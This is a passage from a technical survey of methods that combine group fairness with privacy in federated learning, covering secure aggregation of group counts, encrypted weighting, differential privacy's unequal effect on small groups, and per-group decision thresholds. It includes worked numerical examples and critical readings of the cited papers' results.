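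In the first variant, PrivFairFL-Pre, every client splits its four counts into shares for the servers. The servers add the counts up, include noise, and calculate a weight for each combination of group $s$ and label $y$:

$$W(s,y) = \frac{N}{4\,\tilde{C}(s,y)}$$

Here $\tilde{C}(s,y)$ is the noisy count and $N$ is the sum of all four. The clients train with these weights.

PrivFairFL-Pre makes all four combinations of group and label equally large, whereas the reweighing of Kamiran and Calders keeps the overall size of each group and the overall share of favourable labels. In the earlier example, 30 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women have the favourable label. PrivFairFL-Pre gives those 10 women a weight of 100 / (4 × 10) = 2.5 instead of 1.6, and everyone else a weight of 0.83. Half of each group then has the favourable label in the weighted data, although the true overall share is 40%.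 A model trained on those data may therefore give too many favourable predictions in both groups.

The servers never publish the counts, but they still need to add noise because the formula can be used to recover a count from a weight. Anyone who knows that there are 100 records and sees a weight of 2.5 can calculate that 100 / (4 × 2.5) = 10 women have the favourable label. Noise is the only protection for this count, because the shares only hide who contributed to it.

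The second variant, PrivFairFL-Post, leaves training unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group afterwards. Each phone has its owner's group on record, so it can apply the right threshold without disclosing the group. But using separate thresholds is a form of treatment disparity, which carries legal risks.

PrivFairFL-Pre was 58.5% accurate at ε = 1 on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings used to predict whether someone will like a film. Its equalised odds gap by sex was 0.051 and its equal opportunity gap was 0.042, compared with 0.141 and 0.091 for a model trained on pooled data without these protections. The 2022 paper defines its fairness measures unusually, so these gaps are safer to compare with each other than with other papers' results.

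Calculating the counts took 0.02 seconds at its fastest, while finding the thresholds took about 14 days under the strictest security setting. Counting requires little more than addition. To choose a threshold, the servers have to compare people's hidden scores with possible cut-offs, and they have to exchange messages for every comparison. A federation could easily calculate the counts, but to find the thresholds it would have to accept weaker security or use a sample of its records.

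### SaFer-FL

*Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning* (El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFer-FL, a method from the French research institute EURECOM that does not use the separate servers. Clients send their four counts through the same secure aggregation that protects their model updates, and the server calculates the weights from the totals. This simplification is sensible because adding four numbers does not require multiparty computation.

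El Bacha and colleagues also object that multiparty computation becomes a bottleneck with thousands of clients. That is doubtful for counts, given the 0.02 seconds, and in SaFer-FL each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. A stronger objection is that a federation may not find independent organisations willing to run the servers. However, SaFer-FL still needs a trustworthy dealer to hand out all the secret keys at the start, because a dealer who kept the keys could unmask individual clients.

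The second proposed improvement concerns the weights. El Bacha and colleagues argue that the $N$ in PrivFairFL's formula lets the larger group dominate, and they replace it with

$$N' = \alpha N_{\text{un}} + \beta N_{\text{p}}$$

$N_{\text{un}}$ and $N_{\text{p}}$ are the numbers of records from the disadvantaged and advantaged groups, while $\alpha$ is the share of clients in the advantaged group and $\beta$ is the share in the disadvantaged group. In the MovieLens sample, about 32% of the 75 users are women. If women also supplied 32% of the ratings, $N'$ would be $(0.68 \times 0.32 + 0.32 \times 0.68)N \approx 0.44N$, and every weight would shrink to about 44% of its previous size.

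Shrinking every weight by the same factor cannot favour one group over another. In SaFer-FL it has no effect at all, because each client minimises a weighted average:

$$L_u = \frac{\sum_i W(s_i,y_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i W(s_i,y_i)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on record $i$. The factor of 0.44 appears above and below the line and cancels. Training with the new constant is therefore the same as training with the old one. This also disposes of a puzzle in the other experiment, on COMPAS, where each client holds records of both men and women and it is unclear which clients would count as advantaged.

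The division also cancels any extra weight for a group, because all the records on a phone belong to one group. Only the ratio between the weights for the two labels remains. SaFer-FL therefore still balances the labels within each group, but it does not give a woman's phone more weight to compensate for there being fewer women.

The comparison with PrivFairFL-Pre needs similar care. The table shows the MovieLens results from El Bacha and colleagues, who define the equalised odds gap as the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, not the larger of the two.

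| Method | ε | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no correction | none | 62.39% | 0.141 | 0.091 |
| PrivFairFL-Pre | 1 | 58.52% | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| SaFer-FL | none | 61.97% | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| SaFer-FL | 10 | 61.18% | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| SaFer-FL | 5 | 59.84% | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| SaFer-FL | 1 | 58.84% | 0.042 | 0.001 |

El Bacha and colleagues write that they implemented all three methods, but their rows for PrivFairFL-Pre and FedAvg appear to be copied from the 2022 paper. All three figures for PrivFairFL-Pre are identical to that paper's figures at ε = 1, and both gaps for FedAvg are identical to its gaps for pooled training. A new run on a sample of 75 users would be unlikely to match to the last digit. They also left out PrivFairFL-Pre on COMPAS because its developers had not studied that dataset, which would not have prevented El Bacha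 and colleagues from running the method themselves.

If so, the claim that SaFer-FL without noise beats PrivFairFL-Pre compares a method without differential privacy to one with it. When both use ε = 1, SaFer-FL is only 0.3 percentage points more accurate, and its equalised odds gap is 0.009 smaller. Its equal opportunity gap of 0.001 is far below PrivFairFL-Pre's 0.042, but this may well be luck, because SaFer-FL's gap rises to 0.036 at ε = 5, where there is less noise. SaFer-FL's equalised odds gap of 0.042 is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so an equal opportunity gap of 0.001 implies that the groups' false positive rates differ by about 0.083. The same arithmetic gives 0.060 for PrivFairFL-Pre, which would make it better on this measure, though its unusual definitions make even that uncertain.

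ε also means different things in the two methods. SaFer-FL adds noise to the model updates but not to the counts, so the server sees the exact totals and the exact number of clients in each group. If one phone joins and the federation recounts, the change reveals its owner's sex. The paper's guarantee of differential privacy for the whole system therefore does not hold for these numbers. It would hold if each client added a share of the noise to its counts, as clients already do for the updates.

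The COMPAS results, with 20 simulated clients, are better evidence that the correction itself works. Without noise, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.121 with FedAvg to 0.025, and accuracy fell from 70.8% to 70.4%. At ε = 1, the gap was 0.070 and accuracy was 68.0%.

### Encrypting the weights of clients

FairFed needs more than totals, because each client's weight depends on its local gap. Bendoukha and colleagues designed an encrypted version in which the server sets these weights without being able to read the gaps. Before training, the clients jointly create a key, of which each holds a part. One round then runs as follows:

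1. Each client encrypts its model update and its local gap and sends both to the server.
2. The server calculates each client's weight from the encrypted gap, multiplies the encrypted update by it and adds up the results.
3. The server returns the encrypted sum of the weighted updates and the encrypted sum of the weights.
4. Enough clients cooperate to decrypt the two sums, and they divide one by the other to get the new model.

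The clients do the division because the encryption scheme, CKKS, supports addition and multiplication but not division. Absolute values and exponentials are also hard to compute in CKKS, and the version of FairFed that Bendoukha and colleagues started from uses both. It multiplies each client's FedAvg weight by $e^{-\beta|F_k - F|}$, where $F_k$ is the client's local gap and $F$ is the global gap. They replaced this factor with $1 - \beta(F_k - F)^2$, which needs only multiplication and subtraction.

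The substitute reduces a client's weight much less when the difference is small. With $\beta = 1$, a client whose gap differs from the global gap by 0.10 keeps 99% of its weight instead of 90%. If the difference is 0.25, it keeps 94% instead of 78%. Most clients would therefore have almost the same influence as in FedAvg, and the fairness of the final model would depend mainly on the clients' own corrections.

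Encryption added about 5% to the total running time for the Adult and COMPAS datasets, and 2% for a larger model trained on photographs of faces. The percentages are small because local training takes most of the time. For a hundred clients and a medium-sized key, creating the key took 9 seconds if any five clients could decrypt and 146 seconds if decryption required 80.

Network traffic can matter more than running time. By the paper's formula, ten clients that jointly decrypt a model of two million parameters exchange a total of about 2.7 gigabytes in every round, which is feasible for banks but not for phones.

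On the Adult dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute and ten clients, the final model had an accuracy of 79% to 81% and an equal opportunity difference between −0.02 and +0.05, depending on how unevenly the groups were spread. Bendoukha and colleagues judged how much encryption worsened accuracy and fairness by comparing results like these with those Ezzeldin and colleagues published. The set-ups differed, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

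CKKS gives approximate results, and Bendoukha and colleagues suggest that its rounding errors can also serve as noise for differential privacy. They estimate values of ε from 5.9 to more than 100 for Adult. Even the lowest value allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 365, so a federation should not rely on rounding errors alone.

A good reason to prefer encryption to masks is that masks no longer cancel if the server multiplies each client's masked update by a different weight. The original FairFed avoids this problem by having clients apply their own weights, but the server then has to trust them to use the right ones.

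### False reports

Hiding each client's numbers also hides mistakes and lies. If branch A reports 80 approved women instead of 8, the total in the first example rises from 31 to 103, and the weight for approved women falls to roughly a third of what it should be. The server cannot detect the error or identify the branch responsible.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* addresses this with a protocol called CryptoFair-FL. Each client counts its predictions by group, adds noise and encrypts the results. The server adds up the encrypted counts, and a sufficient number of clients decrypt the totals, which give the global gap. To catch false reports, each client also publishes a commitment, which fixes its number without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the number lies between zero and the client's number of records but reveals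 nothing more.

A hospital with 1,000 patients can then no longer report a count of 5,000 or −50, but it can still report 80 instead of 8. The proof shows only that the reported count is possible, so the term "verifiable fairness" overstates what it guarantees. To prove that the count is correct, a client would have to commit to its individual records and prove that it ran the model on them correctly. Even then, it could have entered the wrong group or label in those records. The published steps also do not show how the proof, which covers the count before noise is added, is tied to the noisy count that the client encrypts.

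The protocol was tested on intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, with race as the sensitive attribute. The statistical parity gap was 0.231 with FedAvg, 0.142 when each hospital made its own correction, and 0.031 with CryptoFair-FL, whose AUROC was 0.015 lower than FedAvg's. One check of the global gap took 13 seconds with ten clients and about three minutes with 100, compared with 25 hours for a straightforward use of homomorphic encryption with 100 clients. With 50 clients and an image model, total traffic rose from 470 to 1,145 gigabytes.

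Clients may have a reason to lie about how fair their data are. *OursFed*, a 2026 conference paper by Xin, Lu and colleagues, studies federations that reward clients according to the fairness and amount of their data. It shows that with a simple reward for each category of client, clients do best by claiming the highest level of fairness, whatever their true gap.

Their remedy is a menu of contracts. Each contract names a level of fairness, a cost per record, a number of records to train on and a reward, and the server sets these so that every client gains most from the contract that matches its true situation. If a client's fairness is $f$ (one minus its gap), its cost per record is $c$, and the contract requires $z$ records for a reward $r$, then its gain is

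$$u = f\,r - c\,z$$

Suppose one contract requires 1,000 records for a reward of 20, and another requires 500 records for a reward of 13. Each record costs the client 0.01. A client with a fairness of 0.9 gains 8 from the first contract and 6.7 from the second, so it chooses the first. A client with a fairness of 0.6 gains 2 from the first and 2.8 from the second, so it chooses the second, and their choices reveal which client has the higher fairness.

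The calculation works only if the payment depends on the client's true fairness. If the server knows only what the client reports, the less fair client can pick the first contract, claim a fairness of 0.9 and gain 8 instead of 2.8. The server would therefore need another way to find the true gap, such as testing the client's model on the server's own data.

Xin and colleagues deal separately with clients that accidentally report wrong figures because their data are noisy. These clients estimate the gap between groups from smoothed curves instead of raw counts, so a few altered records change it less. On two real datasets, their method, OursFed, improved group fairness by 28.6% over earlier methods and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7%. However, smoothing does not detect clients that deliberately report false figures.

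An independent auditor could compare a random sample of each client's records with its reports, much as auditors check company accounts. This would catch many false reports that the cryptography does not detect. But it would also give an outsider access to the sensitive attribute, and the law bans access by other parties when a European client relies on Article 4a to process ethnicity.

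## Adding privacy noise to model training

Protecting the group counts does not protect the model updates, and even a secure sum of updates can reveal whose data went into training. Adding noise during training limits this leakage, but it can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

### The formal guarantee

Let $M$ be a procedure that includes random noise, such as a training run, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

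$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The guarantee for noisy counts had δ = 0. In training, δ is usually a small positive number, often about one divided by the number of records. This allows probabilities to exceed the limit slightly. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ rises from 148 at ε = 5 to almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

Two properties make the definition practical for training. First, the combined ε of several calculations on the same records is at most the sum of their ε values, so calculations with ε = 1 and ε = 2 have a combined ε of at most 3. Second, later processing of a noisy result cannot weaken the guarantee, so the server may average and reuse the result freely.

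The privacy guarantee can cover a single record, everything one person contributed, or a whole client. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) defines a version for federations in which each client has its own ε and δ. Everything a client sends must meet the guarantee for that client's records.

### Private gradient descent

The standard method changes how training uses each batch of records:

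1. Compute a separate gradient for every record.
2. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit $C$, shorten it to $C$ without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to the sum, and divide by the number of records in the batch.
4. Adjust the parameters using this noisy average.

In symbols, for a batch of $b$ records with gradients $g_i$, the noisy average is

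$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Without clipping, one unusual record could change the sum by any amount, so no fixed level of noise would hide its effect. In federated training, each client can run these steps on its own records. Alternatively, clients can train normally and clip their whole updates, and noise is added to the sum. This version protects a client's entire contribution, which suits federations where the clients are phones.

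Clipping affects groups unequally because records that the model predicts badly have long gradients, and clipping shortens any gradient above a set limit. Suppose the limit is 2 and a batch has 98 records from a well-served group, with gradients of length 2, and two from a poorly served group, with gradients of length 10. Clipping leaves the 98 gradients unchanged and shortens the other two to length 2. The two records' share of the total gradient length falls from 9% (20 of 216) to 2% (4 of 200).

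Noise makes this worse. If the gradients within each group point the same way, a noise standard deviation of 1.6 is less than 1% of the large group's total gradient but 40% of the small group's.

Reweighing does not easily repair this. The weight of 1.6 given to some women's records in the earlier example would lengthen a gradient from 10 to 16, but clipping would still shorten it to 2. A client could apply the weight after clipping, but one record could then add 3.2 to the sum, and hiding that record would take 1.6 times as much noise for everyone.

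### When noise widens the gap

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) first demonstrated the unequal effect. Its most detailed test used images of handwritten digits, with 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, while a private model with ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

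Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and so did noise alone. Combining them caused the large loss, and training for longer did not help. After 60 passes through the data, the gradients for the 8s were still about ten times as long as those for common digits, a sign that the model had not learned the 8s.

The same paper found larger accuracy losses for darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images, and for tweets in African-American English. Group size did not fully explain the losses. In a test with nature photographs, the private model classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare. In a federated test on Reddit posts, the private model was less accurate for users with medium-sized vocabularies, about equally accurate for those with large ones, and more accurate for those with very small ones.

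Two later papers compared private and ordinary federated training before adding their own corrections. *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) used the Adult data and a set of digits altered to look as if written in black pen, blue pen or chalk. *PUFFLE* (Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues, 2024) used celebrity photographs and two sets of census records, with sex as the attribute.

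| Data | Gap measured | Ordinary | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | False negative rate | 0.121 | 0.169 | 0.148 |
| Altered digits | Accuracy | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.409 |
| Celebrity photographs | Favourable predictions | 0.170 | not tested | 0.151 |
| Dutch census | Favourable predictions | 0.246 | not tested | 0.234 |
| American census | Favourable predictions | 0.236 | not tested | 0.224 |

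On Adult, clipping caused the harm and adding noise caused no more, although the noisy run also drew 1,000 people per round instead of 200. On the digits, noise caused severe harm because the federation had only a few thousand users. When Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues drew 2,000 users per round and set the noise as if the population were 100 times larger, the gap was 0.157, not far above the gap under ordinary training. Each person in a larger population takes part less often, so the same protection needs less noise.

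In the last three rows, noise did not widen the gap. (In the American data, the gap was 0.243 at a weaker privacy setting, within the variation between runs.) Neither men nor women are a small group overall in these datasets. Rates of favourable predictions can also stay level while one group's predictions become less accurate, which these figures would not show. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) treats unequal loss of accuracy as a separate problem from meeting a fairness measure under privacy.

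### Constrained training

The method of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues sets a tolerance $\alpha$ for the distance between each group and the whole population:

$$\left| \frac{F}{n} - \frac{F_a}{n_a} \right| \le \alpha$$

For equal opportunity, $n$ is the number of people with the favourable label, and $F$ is the number of those people whom the model wrongly rejects. $F_a$ and $n_a$ are the same counts for group $a$. The excess is the distance minus the tolerance, so a distance of 0.12 and a tolerance of 0.02 give an excess of 0.10. Each round, the server increases the weight on the fairness term in proportion to the excess, until the model meets the tolerance.

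Each person's device uses the sensitive attribute in its local calculations. The device combines its gradient, errors by group and group counts into one list of numbers and clips the whole list. Secure aggregation adds up the lists, and noise is added once, to the sum. The privacy guarantee covers everything a person contributed. However, devices can take only one training step per round, so training requires more communication than with FedAvg.

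On Adult, with ε = 2, the gap in false negative rates fell from 0.148 to 0.001, and accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.1%. On the digits, accuracy fell to 9.3%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The accuracy gap there was only 0.015 because the model performed almost equally badly for all groups.

The method is more sensitive to noise than ordinary private training because it divides one noisy total by another. If the noise reverses the sign of the estimated gap, the correction pushes the model the wrong way. With the noise set for a population 100 times larger, the method reduced the gap from 0.157 to 0.074, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.3%.

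### Two-stage training

*Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy* (Padala, Damle and Gujar, 2021) handles fairness and privacy in separate steps. Each client first trains a model with a fairness penalty, using the sensitive attribute and no noise. The client then uses private gradient descent to train a second model to imitate the first one's predictions, and sends only the second model to the server.

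The experiments measured accuracy, statistical parity and equalised odds on the Adult dataset, Dutch census records and bank customer data, with ε up to 10. Only 3% of the Adult records were of women with high incomes, so the tests of equalised odds used just two clients.

Padala and colleagues take the privacy guarantee for the second stage directly from ordinary private gradient descent, which assumes that changing one record changes only one gradient. In their method, changing one record can also change the first model, whose predictions can affect every gradient in the second stage. The stated ε therefore does not cover everything the second model may reveal.

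They also duplicated records, especially from minority groups, to give clients equal amounts of data. A person whose record appears twice has roughly twice the stated ε, so the duplication weakened privacy protection most for the minority groups it was supposed to help.

### PUFFLE's adjustable penalty

In PUFFLE, each client measures the gap in prediction rates between groups in every batch and combines two gradients:

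$$g = (1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{loss}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{gap}}$$

The first lowers the prediction error and the second lowers the gap. Developers choose a target gap, and the client adjusts $\lambda$ to reach it. $\lambda$ rises when the measured gap is above the target, such as 0.16 against a target of 0.06, and falls when the gap is below it. A client with only one group uses the other group's rates from the server, which calculates them from counts that all the clients send.

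Training adds noise to the gradients, the measured gap that sets $\lambda$, and the counts. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for these three. The noise on the measured gap must be large enough to hide a change of 1, because a batch may contain only one person from a group, and that person's data can change the gap by that much. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, a single noisy measurement is uninformative, so the client uses a running average.

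The table shows accuracy for the strictest target in each dataset.

| Data | ε | Target gap | No noise or penalty | Noise only | Penalty only | Both | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 5 | 0.04 | 90.8% | 87.4% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 0.040 |
| Dutch census | 0.5 | 0.06 | 81.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% | 63.3% | 0.047 |
| American census | 1 | 0.06 | 78.2% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.067 |

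On the American census data, with 1.66 million records, adding privacy and greatly reducing the gap together lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy far more than the noise did. Accuracy there fell by a quarter of its original value, more than the 17% maximum that Corbucci and colleagues give in their summary.

Tuning also had a large effect. With a fixed $\lambda$, the photograph model reached the same gap of 0.040 with 77.5% accuracy. For this target, accuracy was lower at ε = 8 than at ε = 5, even though ε = 8 gives weaker privacy and adds less noise. The differences between neighbouring settings therefore probably reflect tuning more than the effect of privacy.

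### What the theory proves

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite earlier proofs that exact equal opportunity is incompatible with differential privacy for any model of non-trivial accuracy. When δ = 0, any model that training can produce from one dataset must also be possible, with some small probability, after one record changes. Records can be changed one at a time until the whole dataset is different, so the same model must be possible from any dataset. A model guaranteed to be exactly fair would therefore have to be fair on every dataset, and only a model that ignores its inputs is. The conflict disappears if a small gap between groups is acceptable.

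Xue and Yu prove how small the gap and the error can be with a method called FDP-Fair, which sets a separate threshold for each group. If groups 1 and 0 have population shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, the most accurate classifier within a given statistical parity gap approves people whose probability of the favourable label is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau}{2\pi_1} \ \text{ in group 1,} \qquad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\tau}{2\pi_0} \ \text{ in group 0}$$

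With shares of 70% and 30% and $\tau = 0.06$, the thresholds are 0.54 and 0.40. The clients estimate the shares and probabilities from half of their records, add noise and send the results to the server. They use the other half to find $\tau$. Each client counts how many people in each group fall into narrow ranges of scores, and into ranges two, four and eight times as wide, and so on. With 64 narrow ranges, one person affects only six counts, so the noise can be moderate. The server adds up the noisy counts and picks the smallest $\tau$ that brings the gap close enough to the limit.

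The method has three guarantees. Everything a client sends satisfies its own $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. The gap exceeds the chosen limit by no more than a small amount, with high probability. With one client and $N$ records, a simpler version of the method keeps this excess to the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}$$

For 10,000 records and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the sampling error term is 0.01 and the privacy term is 0.0001, so sampling contributes far more error than privacy noise does.

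The third guarantee limits the extra prediction error, which comes from four sources: the difficulty of the task, the privacy noise added in learning it, the fairness constraint, and the privacy noise added in enforcing fairness. The last two add no error if the best unconstrained classifier is already fair enough. The error from privacy noise depends on $SN^2\varepsilon^2$ for $S$ clients with $N$ records each. Dividing the same records among ten clients instead of one makes this quantity ten times smaller, because every client adds its own noise.

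The proofs assume that all clients' records follow the same distribution and that no group's share is close to zero. They leave out clients with differing distributions and very small groups, the two hardest cases for fairness. In simulations, Xue and Yu confirmed that error rises when 7,200 records are spread over more clients. In their tests on Adult and on law school records, the gap stayed within the limit, but these tests used a single client. Using the thresholds also requires knowing the sensitive attribute at prediction time, which the law may forbid.

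### Noise on the attribute itself

A client could add noise only to the sensitive attribute, not to the gradients. In *FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the client randomly changes some people's recorded group before training. With two groups, it keeps the true group with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, or 73% at ε = 1. This protects the attribute but not the other features, and it doesn't guarantee hiding whether someone's data was used in training. The published algorithm also redraws the random changes for every batch, so the total ε grows with each round.

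Sun and colleagues argue that such protection hampers the detection of disparity. For two groups of equal size, their formula implies that the gap between the recorded groups is

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon - 1}{e^\varepsilon + 1} \times \text{the true gap}$$

At ε = 1, a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.09 and would pass a limit of 0.10. Anyone who knows ε can correct this by dividing the measured gap by the factor that shrank it. This correction increases the sampling error, so an equally precise estimate requires about five times as many people at ε = 1 and 400 times as many at ε = 0.1.

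The problem is worse for a small group. Suppose 100 people belong to a minority and 900 to the majority. At ε = 1, the client correctly records about 73 minority members and wrongly records about 242 majority members as minority. Fewer than a quarter of the people recorded as minority are minority members, so a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.04.

Sun and colleagues also state a threshold for ε below which a federation cannot reliably detect a violation. They list it among their assumptions without proof, and it conflicts with their own formula. For a true gap of 0.20 and a limit of 0.10, the stated threshold is zero, but the formula gives about 1.1.

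Their experiments add little support. The largest reported reduction in disparity, 42.9%, came from a test without privacy noise. With noise, on the Adult dataset with age as the sensitive attribute, their method had the smallest gap of five methods at ε = 1 and above, but the second smallest at the stricter settings of ε = 0.1 and 0.01. This contradicts the summary's claim that the method was best under strict privacy. Most of these gaps varied by about 0.2 over three runs, which is more than many of the differences between methods.

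### Choosing ε for the smallest group

A suitable ε for the whole dataset may be useless for a group of 100 people. In the single-client version of Xue and Yu's method, the noise on the measured gap has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{n_{\min}\,\varepsilon}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the records used to set the thresholds. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1, this is 0.001 for 10,000 people, 0.011 for 1,000 and 0.106 for 100. In the last case, the noise is about twice the ordinary sampling error in the group's approval rate and would hide a gap of 10 percentage points. If every client adds its own noise, the relevant number is the size of the group at each client.

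This calculation covers only the measurement, not whether the model can learn from the group. A federation can test that by trying several values of ε on public or synthetic data with the same group sizes. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test, when only 50 images of the digit 8 were kept, the private model could not learn them at any ε below 10.

Raising ε can restore the small group's accuracy, but it weakens privacy protection for people who are often the most exposed to membership inference. It is better to set the highest acceptable ε first, according to the harm a leak could do, and then improve accuracy in other ways, such as recruiting more clients or adding noise once to a secure sum instead of separately at each client. If the group is still too small, the federation can merge it with another for measurement or leave its gap unmeasured, and should report which it did.

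A reported ε means little unless the paper also states δ, which unit ε protects and which outputs it covers. SaFer-FL's ε, for example, covers the model updates but not the exact group counts. Trial runs to choose settings also add to the privacy loss if they use the same records. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge this loss but leave it out of the figures they report.

The report should also give the accuracy that each group lost to privacy. *Disparate impact in differential privacy from gradient misalignment*, by Esipova and colleagues, supplies a measure, which *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) sets out as

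$$\pi_k = \text{acc}(w^*; D_k) - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{acc}(\tilde w; D_k)\big]$$

Here $D_k$ is the data of group $k$, $w^*$ is the best model without noise, and $\tilde w$ is the private model, averaged over several runs. In the digit experiment, the loss in accuracy was 20 percentage points for the 8s and 1 point for the 2s. The model without noise must not be released, and publishing accuracy by group needs its own share of the privacy budget ε. For a very small group, the noise this requires may make the published figure useless.

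## Keeping the attribute out of joint training

If a federation trains its shared model for accuracy alone, no client has to send group counts or gaps, and nobody has to add noise to protect them. The clients then have to deal with any disparity another way. Those that hold the sensitive attribute can correct the model's predictions on their own computers after training. Those that lack it can use a training method that needs no group labels, or guess each person's group.

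### Separate thresholds for each group

Suppose the shared model gives every loan applicant at a branch a score of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the branch approves everyone above 0.5. Its past records show who repaid:

| Score | Men who repaid | Men who defaulted | Women who repaid | Women who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 20 | 8 | 36 |

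The model approves 48 of the 60 men who repaid (80%) and 20 of the 40 women who repaid (50%), an equal opportunity difference of −0.30. If the branch lowers the threshold for women to 0.3, it approves 32 of those 40 women, also 80%, and the difference is zero. Accuracy falls from 77% to 74%, because 18 of the 30 additional loans go to women who default.

The branch never shares anyone's sex, but it must know each new applicant's sex to apply the right threshold. The law may forbid this even where it allows using sex in training. PrivFairFL's threshold variant has the same drawback, though it sets one pair of thresholds for the whole federation.

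The new thresholds also leave the false positive rates unequal. The branch now lends to 40% of the women who default and 20% of the men who do. Equalised odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match between groups, and Hardt and colleagues showed how to achieve this by changing some decisions at random. Their method sets a probability of final approval for each of four groups: men the model approved, men it refused, women it approved and women it refused. Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives the four probabilities that equalise the rates with the fewest errors.

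Starting from the single threshold of 0.5, the branch would randomly refuse about 35% of the men the model approved and approve about 3% of the women it refused. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 52% and a false positive rate of 13%. Accuracy would fall to 69%, and most of the equality would come from treating men worse.

### Local correction on four datasets

*A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (Zhou and Goel, 2025) tested this random correction in simulated federations of four clients. The clients first trained a shared model with ordinary FedAvg. Each client then calculated its own four probabilities from its local training records. The table shows the clients' average equalised odds gap and the accuracy for the most uneven split of the data.

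| Data and attribute | Gap: FedAvg | Gap: FairFed | Gap: local correction | Accuracy: FedAvg | Accuracy: FairFed | Accuracy: local correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.193 | 0.158 | 0.060 | 84.7% | 83.3% | 82.1% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.088 | 67.0% | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| Heart signals, age over 60 | 0.342 | 0.308 | 0.044 | 79.0% | 78.0% | 68.4% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

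Local correction narrowed the gap far more than FairFed on three datasets, but on two of them it lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. At one COMPAS client, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.2%, little better than random guessing. On the X-rays, where the gap was already small, FairFed did better on average at every level of unevenness. For the two medical datasets, accuracy is the average of the separate rates for people with and without the favourable label.

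Zhou and Goel's comparison favours local correction in one respect, because they measured gaps at each client, which local correction targets directly, whereas FairFed targets the global gap. Their results do not show that local correction would achieve global fairness. Local correction would change nothing in the original two-branch bank, where neither branch has a local gap.

Local correction added almost nothing to the training time, while FairFed increased it from 30 seconds to 78 on Adult. It also lets one hospital correct for age and another for sex without agreeing on a common aim. However, each client needs enough people from every group. When Zhou and Goel tried dividing COMPAS even more unevenly, one client with 822 records had none for one combination of group and label, so they abandoned that setting.

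They also tested a correction that does not need the attribute at prediction time. The client retrains only the last layer of a neural network on local records, with a penalty for differences between groups in true and false positive rates. On the heart signals, this raised accuracy from 79.0% to 80.3% but narrowed the gap only from 0.342 to 0.299. In a trial on unevenly divided COMPAS data, the gap fell almost to zero and accuracy rose. Where the law forbids separate thresholds, this correction is the more promising of the two, but its results vary too much to rely on without a local test.

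### Correcting local and global gaps together

*LoGoFair* presents a way to choose thresholds that limit both kinds of gap. Each client has its own threshold for each group. For statistical parity, a client $c$ approves people in the advantaged group (1) and the disadvantaged group (0) if their scores are at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2p_1} + \frac{\mu_c}{2p_{1,c}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2p_0} - \frac{\mu_c}{2p_{0,c}}$$

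respectively. Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the groups' shares of all records, and $p_{1,c}$ and $p_{0,c}$ are the shares of all records that belong to each group at client $c$. The number $\lambda$ is the same everywhere and corrects the global gap, while $\mu_c$ corrects the client's local gap. (The published formula omits the opposite signs for the two groups, but they follow from the paper's definitions.)

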